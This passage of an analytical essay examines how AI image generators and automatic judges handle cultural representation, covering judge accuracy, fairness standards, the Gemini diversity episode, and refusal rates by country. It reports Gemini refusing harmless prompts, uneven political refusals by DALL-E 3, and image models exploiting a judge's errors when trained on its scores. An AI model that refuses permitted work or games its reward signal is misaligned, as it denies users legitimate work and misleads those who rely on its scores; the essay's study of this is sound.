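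GPT-4o did just as well when the researchers simply asked it the same question as the raters. Since GPT-4o also helped write and check the lists, the method may work largely by passing its knowledge to a weaker model. Testing the lists with GPT-4o as the judge would show whether they add anything else. The lists also let a developer see which features a picture lacks, which isn't possible from a GPT-4o score of 0.48 alone.

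### Training a judge on cultural preferences

Chang and Chen trained a small vision-language model, Phi-3.5-vision, on pairs of CulturalFrames pictures for the same prompt. Each pair has one picture that people scored higher and one that they scored lower. If $r_1$ is the model's score for the preferred picture and $r_2$ its score for the other, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

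For a prompt about a priest blessing herbs in a German church, the trained model scored the preferred picture 1.22 and a picture in which a rater saw no church 0.51. The difference of 0.71 gives a loss of about 0.40. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.11.

Two additions are meant to help the model handle culture. A fixed instruction tells it to consider family roles, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. An extra attention layer gives the model's final stage access to early visual information, because small details such as utensils can fade in later layers.

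The new model chose the picture that people preferred in 83.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 76.8 percent for VQAScore, 72.5 percent for GPT-4o and 52.6 percent for CLIPScore. Guessing would get 50 percent. The new model's lead over VQAScore was smaller on other measures, including the Kendall correlation with people's scores, which was 0.375 for the new model and 0.363 for VQAScore. VQAScore took about 13 times as long per picture.

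Several features of the test make it easier than real use. Chang and Chen removed about 9 percent of pairs because people had scored the two pictures almost equally. They also acknowledge that the other judges had no training on this kind of data. The training and test pairs came from the same benchmark and the same four image generators. People gave GPT-Image-1 much higher scores than FLUX.1-dev, so a judge could get many pairs right by recognising each generator's style rather than assessing the churches or utensils shown. Training on images from three of the generators and testing on pairs that involve the fourth would show how much this matters.

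The preferred picture is also sometimes better because the other omits something the prompt explicitly asked for, such as the German church. A separate score for pairs that differ only in implicit details would be the best evidence that the judge can detect what the prompt leaves out.

### Judging adapted pictures

An adapted picture needs more than one score because it has to suit a new audience and keep something of the original. Khanuja, Iyer and colleagues tested judges on the output of the three 2024 pipelines that adapted photographs for seven countries. They measured cultural relevance, visual similarity, and whether the new picture still shows the same kind of thing.

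One of their judges counts replaced objects. Suppose that a picture for Japan should replace broccoli, a spoon and a dollar bill. If the editor turns the broccoli into a bell pepper, leaves the spoon and turns the dollar into a euro, the score is one out of three. Another judge uses embeddings. It measures whether the picture has moved closer to a sentence $t$ such as "This image is from Japan":

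$$\Delta = \cos(v_{\text{new}}, t) - \cos(v_{\text{old}}, t)$$

The remaining judges are vision-language models that score the pictures directly. The table shows average Kendall correlations with people's ratings:

| Judge | Cultural relevance | Same kind of thing | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced objects | −0.08 | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| Embeddings (SigLIP) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
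| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Molmo 7B | −0.16 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

No judge is best at everything. The embedding judge is excellent at telling whether two pictures look alike but poor at assessing cultural relevance. For example, it would probably give an editor a higher score for adding the colours of the Brazilian flag to a bowl of ramen.

Gemini's high correlation of 0.81 for cultural relevance came from a fairly easy test. Each correlation compares how the judge and people ordered just three pictures, one from each pipeline, and people strongly preferred the pipeline that retrieved real photographs. Suppose a judge always put the retrieved photograph first and guessed the order of the other two. Whenever people also put it first, the judge would get either all three pairs right, for a correlation of 1, or two of the three, for a correlation of 1/3. It would average 0.67 in those cases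 without knowing anything about culture. Khanuja and colleagues point out that the gap between the pipelines was large and that each picture had only one rater.

The three scores shouldn't be combined into a fixed average either, because their importance depends on the purpose. The newscaster in the film *Zootopia* is a moose in the United States and a panda in China, so visual similarity hardly matters for that character. But many readers of translated manga want the pictures left unchanged.

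### An impossible set of correlations

The field's best result comes from a test on memes, although these should be even harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues had six vision-language models score MemeXGen's adaptations. Qwen-VL-Max's overall scores had Pearson correlations of 0.921, 0.964 and 0.894 with those of the three human raters, an average of 0.926. None of the other five models had a correlation above 0.34 with any rater, and three were close to zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that automatic evaluation of this kind of creative work is feasible.

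Published correlations must be consistent with each other, which makes it possible to check this result without the raw data. If a judge agrees closely with two raters, those raters can't disagree much with each other. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores, once each set's average has been subtracted. A correlation of 0.921 is an angle of 22.9 degrees and 0.894 is an angle of 26.6 degrees. Raters 1 and 3 can therefore be at most 49.5 degrees apart. In general, if the judge's correlations with two raters are $a$ and $b$, the correlation between the raters is at least

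$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For raters 1 and 3, this is

$$0.921 \times 0.894 - \sqrt{(1-0.921^2)(1-0.894^2)} \approx 0.823 - 0.175 \approx 0.65$$

The published correlation between them is 0.58. All three pairs can be checked in the same way:

| Raters | Lowest possible correlation | Published correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

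Two of the three pairs fail, by far more than rounding could explain. The separate ratings make the problem worse. On intent preservation, Qwen-VL-Max's ratings correlated at 0.993 with rater 1's and 0.990 with rater 3's. This is possible only if the two raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97 or more, and few people would agree that closely with themselves if they rated the same jokes twice.

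Qwen-VL-Max's correlation with both rater 2 and rater 3 is lower on the overall score than on any of the five ratings averaged to produce it. This is mathematically possible but surprising, because averaging usually cancels some of the noise and raises the correlation.

The correlations between raters and those with the judge can't all be correct for the same memes and scores, but the check doesn't show which figures are wrong. The two kinds of correlation could come from different sets of memes, or one of the calculations could contain an error. Recalculating them from the original ratings would be a small job, and the 0.926 can't be relied on until someone does it.

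### A judge from the same model family

TransMeme provides better evidence about judging memes. Zheng and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen3.5-plus with the averages of five raters for 200 memes, each adapted by four systems:

| Rating | Spearman correlation | Average error (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent preservation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Text and image together | 0.78 | 0.68 |
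| Expression | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The judge's scores correlated least with the human raters' scores on cultural adaptation, the rating most closely tied to the system's purpose. The wide gaps in quality between the four systems probably raise these correlations, as well as the raters' agreement with each other.

The judge agreed with human raters on the best of the four versions 89 percent of the time. For the full ranking, the average Kendall correlation was only 0.42, which means that, ignoring ties, the judge and the raters ordered about 71 percent of pairs the same way. The judge was much better at picking the best version than at ranking the rest. Part of the 89 percent is easy to achieve, though, because a judge that always chose TransMeme would be right whenever people preferred TransMeme.

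The judge, like TransMeme's agents, is a Qwen model. Models can rate their own output too highly, but this can't fully explain TransMeme's lead, because the single-agent system also used Qwen models for planning and drawing. The judge may still be biased towards TransMeme if it rates captions much as TransMeme's Critic does, because the Critic would then tend to select captions that the judge scores highly. The single-agent system has no such step. TransMeme also won clearly with human raters, so its first place doesn't depend on the Qwen judge. The size of its lead on the full 1,000 memes is less certain, as are the results of tests that had only Qwen judges, such as the 180 wins out of 181 for cultural planning. Scoring those memes again with a judge from another company would be an easy check.

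### Lenient judges and different audiences

An automatic judge that agrees with its human raters may still disagree with people elsewhere. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese raters answer questions of taste about 626 generated pictures of food, clothes and buildings. For example, Americans may see a convenience-store meal as low quality, while people in China may see it as fresh and reliable. Raters within each group largely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 and 0.74), but the correlation between the two groups' averages was −0.12. The researchers deliberately included subjects likely to divide the groups, so this figure doesn't show how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

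Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then judged the same pictures. This is how far their scores were from each group's on average, on a five-point scale:

| | From American raters | From Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of American things | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Pictures of Chinese things | 1.83 | 0.94 |

These judges would seem fairly accurate on Chinese subjects to a developer who checked them only against Chinese raters, but poor to one who checked them only against Americans. Whether a Chinese or an American company had made the model mattered little.

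Much of this pattern is explained by the models' leniency. They gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6 to 16 percent of cases, so they tended to match whichever group was more generous. Asking a model to answer as an American helped only partly, and showing it five human-rated examples made its scores for Chinese things slightly less like the Americans' scores. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

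Automatic judges can also be too lenient when they rate accuracy rather than taste. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a model checked 300 pictures of six cultural artifacts against criteria developed with the communities concerned. It agreed with people on 78 to 88 percent of the pictures, but for five of the six artifacts it rated too many pictures as appropriate. People judged most of the pictures inappropriate, so for some artifacts a judge that rejected every picture might have agreed with them just as often.

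### Using judges alongside people

The evidence supports using automatic judges to compare systems that differ widely, as long as the judge has agreed with people on similar material. It doesn't support using them to decide whether machines do as well as people. In a comparison of redesigned film posters, for example, an automatic judge mostly preferred the best system's versions, while the human raters mostly preferred the designers'. A judge's average also can't show what share of pictures is acceptable, since a lenient judge will pass too many. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable unless researchers have checked the judge in each country.

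Automatic judges are often used to choose the best of several pictures, and their correlation with human ratings doesn't directly show how well they do this. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) measures it with selection regret, which is how much lower people rated the chosen picture than the best one. If people rated three pictures 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the judge picks the second, the regret is 0.2. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.23, so the judge did only slightly better than chance.

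Some judges also change their choice when the same pictures appear in a different order. For a small, 4-billion-parameter judge, keeping only the choices that stayed the same in every order left a set that still beat random selection. An 8-billion-parameter judge had little of this bias, and the same rule mostly discarded good choices. Developers therefore need to test a safeguard on the judge they use.

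Training an image model to get high scores from a judge is riskier, because the model will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A similar problem has already appeared in repeated editing, where CLIPScore rose while people's ratings fell sharply. Chang and Chen suggest using their judge for this kind of training but have not yet trained an image generator with it.

A safer approach is to combine an automatic judge's scores with a small number of human ratings. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 pictures and people rate 300 of them. If the judge's average on those 300 is 4.1 and people's is 3.6, researchers can subtract 0.5 from the judge's average for all 10,000. With the best weighting of the judge's scores, a judge whose correlation with people is $r$ reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by a fraction of about $r^2$.

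Correcting an automatic judge's scores with a sample of human ratings would reduce the number of human ratings needed by only about a tenth, given the correlation of 0.31 from CulturalFrames. With TransMeme's judge, the reduction would be nearly half for cultural adaptation, if new systems differed as much as the four in its test. Researchers would need a separate human sample for each country, because a judge may score pictures of Japan half a point too high but score pictures of Poland accurately.

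## What fair treatment of cultures would require

Ratings can show that pictures of one country are worse than pictures of another, but people still have to decide which differences are unfair. Researchers use at least four standards, often without saying which one they mean: equal accuracy, equal variety, freedom from stereotypes, and control by the people depicted. These standards can conflict, for example when someone requests "a family dinner in Lagos". Most people in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, are Yoruba, but many residents have moved there from the rest of the country, and the city has both waterside slums and gated estates.

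### Four standards for one dinner

Equal accuracy requires that people from Lagos find mistakes in pictures of "a family dinner in Lagos" no more often than people from Chicago find them in pictures of "a family dinner in Chicago". This is the easiest standard to measure, but a developer could meet it by making the Chicago pictures worse. If Lagos raters accept 60 percent of their pictures and Chicago raters accept 80 percent, lowering the Chicago rate to 60 percent would make the two equal without helping anyone. A minimum score for every city would avoid this. A system could also meet the standard by producing the same correct picture every time, such as one family eating jollof rice.

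Requiring equal variety rules that out, but the requirement has to specify what the variety is compared with. It could require pictures of dinner in Lagos to vary as much as pictures of dinner in Chicago, or each city's pictures to vary as much as the dinners people there actually eat. The second standard is better because some cities are more diverse than others.

Pictures also have to differ from one another, not just each show a variety of people. When Urman and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "a family", without naming a country, the revised prompt specified an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Ten such pictures would each show a wide range of people but hardly differ from one another.

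Freedom from stereotypes conflicts with making a picture recognisable. Suppose that somebody wears ankara, a bright wax-print cloth, at 20 percent of family dinners in Lagos and 1 percent of those elsewhere, while T-shirts are equally common everywhere (these figures are invented). The evidence that ankara gives for Lagos is

$$\frac{P(\text{ankara} \mid \text{Lagos})}{P(\text{ankara} \mid \text{elsewhere})} = \frac{0.20}{0.01} = 20$$

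Seeing ankara in a picture of a dinner multiplies the odds that the dinner is in Lagos by 20, while seeing a T-shirt leaves them unchanged. The most typical picture of a Lagos dinner might therefore be one that nobody could recognise as Lagos. A model trained to make recognisable pictures will learn to put ankara in every Lagos dinner, although four out of five real ones have none.

This conflict is worst when the user gets only one picture. A set of ten could show ankara in two pictures and ordinary clothes in the other eight. But choosing that split would require knowing how often people actually wear each, and photographs on the web are a poor guide because people photograph parties more than weekday meals.

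Even a realistic picture can repeat a stereotype. In a workshop run by Kiden and colleagues, participants asked Gemini for pictures of children engaging with technology, then of African children, and then of children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the village picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant objected that the African children looked regimented, while the children in the first picture seemed to be enjoying a museum. Both could be right, because one was judging a single picture and the other was comparing it with how the model shows children elsewhere.

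Control by the people depicted is a different kind of standard because it determines who judges a picture rather than what it should show. It can also conflict with freedom from stereotypes. Swiss evaluators judged every picture of their country stereotypical but none demeaning, so a rule against stereotypes would remove pictures these evaluators didn't mind.

### The Gemini episode and the cost of added diversity

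In February 2024, Google's attempt to add variety to the pictures its Gemini chatbot generated produced historically false ones. When users asked for Nazi soldiers, for example, Gemini drew a racially diverse group. About three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

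Google wanted Gemini to show a range of ethnicities when users asked for football players or someone walking a dog. According to Raghavan, the company tuned Gemini to do this but failed to account for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. Gemini also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the model or added instructions to users' prompts. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

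Raghavan's account implies the sensible rule that a system should vary only what the request leaves open. If a user asks for "a family dinner", the system can vary the country, but if the user asks for "a family dinner in Lagos", the results should vary only in the ways that Lagos families do.

People may use false pictures of history to shift blame for past wrongs. Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) argues that images of Black slave owners and colonisers would please somebody who wants to blame slavery on Africans. This use is plausible, but the article presents it as a thought experiment and doesn't report a real case.

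Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much historical accuracy image generators lose when prompted for diversity. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of 756 groups of people who took part in historical events. They then repeated the requests with an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups", and used a classifier to label the race or gender of each face. With these phrases, DALL-E 3's accuracy at showing which racial groups took part fell from 64.9 percent to about 56.5 percent.

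Their headline figure, a 181.66 percent increase in the divergence from real levels of diversity, matches the average of four increases for DALL-E 3, which were about 50 and 63 percent for race and just over 300 percent in both tests for gender. The gender increases are so large in percentage terms because the divergence started at only 5 percentage points and rose by 16. For race, it rose from 19 points to about 30.

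DALL-E 3 was following an explicit request for diversity, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that it lacked historical knowledge. When Wan and colleagues had a language model look up the group on Wikipedia and add what it found to the prompt, accuracy for race rose to about 69 percent, higher than with no diversity phrase. This works for history because there is a record to consult, but Wikipedia has no comparable record of who would be present in an everyday scene, such as a dinner in Lagos.

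OpenAI now offers a similar lookup. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the model can search the web before drawing and produce several pictures from one prompt. index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* puts the maximum at eight and reports OpenAI's claim to have addressed a longstanding Western bias. The benchmarks of cultural accuracy described earlier all used older models, so they can't confirm or contradict this claim. The model could use the eight pictures to show several kinds of Lagos family.

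### Harm to the people depicted and harm to users

Kiden and colleagues distinguish representational harm from quality-of-service harm. Suppose a travel blogger in Oslo asks for a picture of a dinner in Lagos, gets a family outside a thatched hut, and publishes it. The blogger is satisfied, but the picture does representational harm to people in Lagos. A caterer in Lagos who needs six attempts to get a usable picture for a menu suffers a quality-of-service harm, even if nobody else sees the five failures.

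The study by Kiden and colleagues offers direct evidence that pictures can offend the people they depict. Its evaluators considered about half of the stereotyped pictures demeaning. Ugandan evaluators got rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one remarked that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". The objections were clear, though the groups were too small to give precise rates.

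The evidence for wider consequences is much weaker. Ugandan and Swiss evaluators disagreed about how stereotypes affect tourism, but they had no visitor figures, so any effect is an assumption.

The effort users must make to get an acceptable picture is also mostly unmeasured. Workshop participants from minorities said they needed more attempts than others to get a representative picture, if they could get one at all, and Kiden and colleagues recommend studying this effort. If a share $p$ of pictures is acceptable and each attempt is independent, a user needs $1/p$ attempts on average, which is 1.25 when 80 percent are acceptable and 5 when 20 percent are.

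Real users may need more attempts, because attempts aren't always independent. Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini gave suspiciously similar pictures for similar prompts sent close together. They suspect it was reusing stored results to save computation, in which case somebody who starts with a bad picture may keep getting versions of it.

### Charity campaigns and classrooms

The best-documented real use of these pictures is by aid agencies. Down (2025) reported in the *Guardian* article *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* that health charities were increasingly using generated pictures of extreme poverty, partly because of concerns about cost and consent. Midjourney takes barely ten seconds to make a picture that might take a photographer years to get, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). Alenichev,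 de Laat and colleagues (2025) called the trend "poverty porn 2.0" in a comment for *The Lancet Global Health*, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*.

Consent is a serious argument for using AI-generated images in campaigns, because nobody has to photograph a starving child or ask survivors of violence to relive it. But the picture still represents a group of people who haven't agreed to it. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* accepts that saving money could be a defence when aid budgets are falling, and its main objection is that the campaigns went back to old stereotypes.

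For *Artificial Authenticity*, researchers at the University of East Anglia studied how the public responds to AI-generated images. They collected 171 images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization, and more than 400 public comments. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images. Of the comments, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of using AI, 122 were about the quality of the pictures, and only 80 discussed the cause itself. Suitable labels on 85 percent of the images didn't prevent the backlash.

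These figures suggest that generated pictures can distract from a campaign, which harms the charity and perhaps the people it helps. The figures would be more informative if compared with the same count for campaigns that used ordinary photographs, since online commenters may often ignore the cause whatever kind of picture is used. Comments also can't show whether donations fell or whether viewers thought less of the people depicted.

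*‘We can see a savage’*, by Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), is sometimes relevant to the same debate, but it tests captions rather than campaigns. The researchers analysed 3,800 captions that Midjourney wrote for photographs from "human zoos", 19th- and 20th-century exhibitions of colonised people. They conclude that the model interprets people through visual clichés and hierarchies inherited from colonialism. The findings are evidence of how the model captions degrading images, but they don't show how it would caption a dinner in Lagos today or how readers would react.

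There is even less evidence about teaching. *Generative AI and Power Imbalances in Global Education* (2024) asked image generators for a "human robot" and presents the result as an example of racial bias. The paper suggests that students who use these tools for drawing may see only one group of people represented. That could well be true, but a picture of a robot can't show what students learn from it. A classroom study could use generated pictures of family life in Lagos in one class and photographs in another, and have pupils describe family life there before and after the lesson.

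### When systems refuse

A system that refuses to draw the dinner avoids every mistake, and most accuracy scores ignore the refusal. In the CulturalFrames results from Nayak and colleagues, for example, Imagen 3's average of 0.79 for matching the prompt leaves out the 29.5 percent of prompts that it blocked, mainly because they involved children. If each blocked prompt counts as 0, the average becomes

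$$0.79 \times (1 - 0.295) \approx 0.56$$

This is only a rough estimate, but it is lower than the 0.63 for FLUX.1-dev, which blocked nothing.

A ban on pictures of children can apply equally in every country and still affect some users more than others. One CulturalFrames prompt asks for an Indian village elder blessing children at a harvest festival, which nobody can draw without children. About half of Nigerians are under 20, so a picture of a family dinner in Lagos with only adults would often look odd. Developers have a serious reason for such a ban, because a tool that draws realistic children can also produce abusive images, and a blanket rule is harder to get around than case-by-case judgment. However, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 blocked only five of the 983 CulturalFrames prompts, so a developer can permit most of these scenes and still use a filter.

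Political refusals differ more clearly between countries. Urman and colleagues found these refusal rates when they gave DALL-E 3 prompts about politics:

| Context (language) | Refused |
|---|---|
| China (Chinese) | 72% |
| Taiwan (Chinese) | 66% |
| Ukraine (Ukrainian) | 52% |
| Russia (Russian) | 50% |
| English-speaking contexts | under 17% |

The percentages probably refer to pictures rather than prompts. Each context had 20 political prompts, and 72 percent of 20 isn't a whole number, but the researchers requested five pictures per prompt, or 100 per context. Only 152 of all 8,960 prompts produced no picture.

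Urman and colleagues describe the affected contexts as non-Western and often non-democratic, but the type of government can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies. Conflicts and disputed borders may have triggered the filter, or the language of the prompts may have. Sending the Taiwanese prompts in English would help separate the effect of language from that of political context. Whatever the cause, a teacher in Taipei who wanted a picture of an election would have had more trouble getting it than a teacher in Leeds.

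The newer systems in the audit were more even. GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20 percent of prompts on any subject, with no major skew between contexts, and Imagen refused none. Requests that reverse a familiar hierarchy may still be a problem. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* recounts a panel at which the researcher Arsenii Alenichev described asking a system to depict Black African doctors helping poor, sick white children. The system refused. A more complex prompt worked, but over successive versions the doctor became white and the children Black. One researcher's demonstration doesn't show how often such requests fail.

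A participant in Kiden and colleagues' workshops suggested that a model should decline to depict a small community that doesn't want its information used for training. A refusal can therefore respect a community or exclude it, depending largely on whether the community asked for it.

### Who should decide

People in Lagos know best whether a picture of their city is wrong or insulting. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' study wanted developers to hire cultural experts and to consult communities both before and after building a system. They also worried that companies would take cultural material and leave communities with no control over it. For charity campaigns, the East Anglia researchers recommend that local people help write the prompts and approve the final pictures.

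Fair treatment is hard to judge because no single person can speak for a whole culture. When three Nigerian evaluators assessed a picture of "a person in Nigeria", the woman, who still lived there, found it demeaning, but the two men, who lived abroad, didn't. One evaluator noted that none of the breakfasts pictured looked typically Igbo, but a Yoruba family's breakfast wouldn't be expected to. Irish evaluators who lived abroad minded the constant Guinness in the images more than those in Ireland, because it reminded them of remarks they had put up with.

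Groups may disagree about how much accuracy matters. In interviews quoted in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, participants from the Global South tended to accept a moderate range of pictures that weren't always accurate, while American participants wanted the system to be either fully accurate or open about its mistakes. A few quotations can't establish what either population thinks, but they are a reason not to assume that every community would set the same standard.

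Developers can't avoid deciding what their systems show, because a system has to produce something even when the prompt names no country. They also control the training data and the filters, and the public can hold them responsible, as it did with Gemini. But they lack the standing to say what a good picture of another culture contains. Urman and colleagues declined to say this even for the countries they studied, arguing that it requires working with the people concerned. The same reasoning applies to developers.

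Users know what they need a picture for. A novelist may want an unusual Lagos family and a geography teacher a typical one. Workshop participants suggested that models offer pictures from several settings and let the user pick, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes further controls such as sketches and templates. But Hall and colleagues found that outsiders accept stereotypes as representative more often than local people do. The blogger in Oslo may therefore pick the hut, so giving users more choice can lead to worse pictures of other people's cultures.

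The case for leaving fair treatment to markets is that customers can refuse to pay for bad pictures. The Independent's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* calls on charities to stop buying generated stock images so that the trade dies out. The public reaction in the East Anglia study gives charities a practical reason to do so. However, the people in poverty pictures rarely buy them, and a company loses little revenue if Rohingya users give up on its product. Donors' wishes can also conflict with the interests of the people depicted. In the East Anglia study, donors often rejected generated pictures because they wanted an authentic witness, even when showing a real person would have taken away some of that person's privacy.

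I would not give any of these groups the whole decision.

Local people can best judge which outputs are wrong or insulting, and users which ones suit their purpose. Developers should have to publish their defaults and refusal rates by country so that both groups can see the choices made for them.

### Adapting pictures to the user's country

Some workshop participants wanted models to take the user's location into account. Someone in Lagos who typed "a family dinner" would then get an image of a Nigerian dinner instead of an American one, without having to name the city.

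The objection to this kind of adaptation is that it can itself stereotype people. A user in Lagos might belong to a Lebanese family, or might need a picture of Thanksgiving for an English lesson. A system that assumes Nigerians want Nigerian food on the table is guessing what a person wants from where they live, and if it guesses badly, it will add ankara and jollof rice where they don't belong. A model made this mistake in the film posters described earlier, when it added a Japanese room for the Japanese market.

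The usual reply is that users can reject the adaptation, and that the American default is also a guess, which is wrong for far more people in Lagos than the adaptation is. This is a good reply when the system tells users what it has changed and lets them undo it easily. It is much weaker when a hidden prompt revision makes the change, because people can't reject something they don't know about. Many of Kiden and colleagues' participants were unaware of the Western default until they saw the pictures. The audience of an advertisement can't reject the adaptation either, because they see only the version that the advertiser chose for their country.

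Researchers could easily measure how often users would reject an adaptation. They could show people in Lagos several adapted and unadapted pictures of dinner, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they would use for a purpose of their own. If a third of them chose unadapted pictures, automatic adaptation would be the wrong default for that third.
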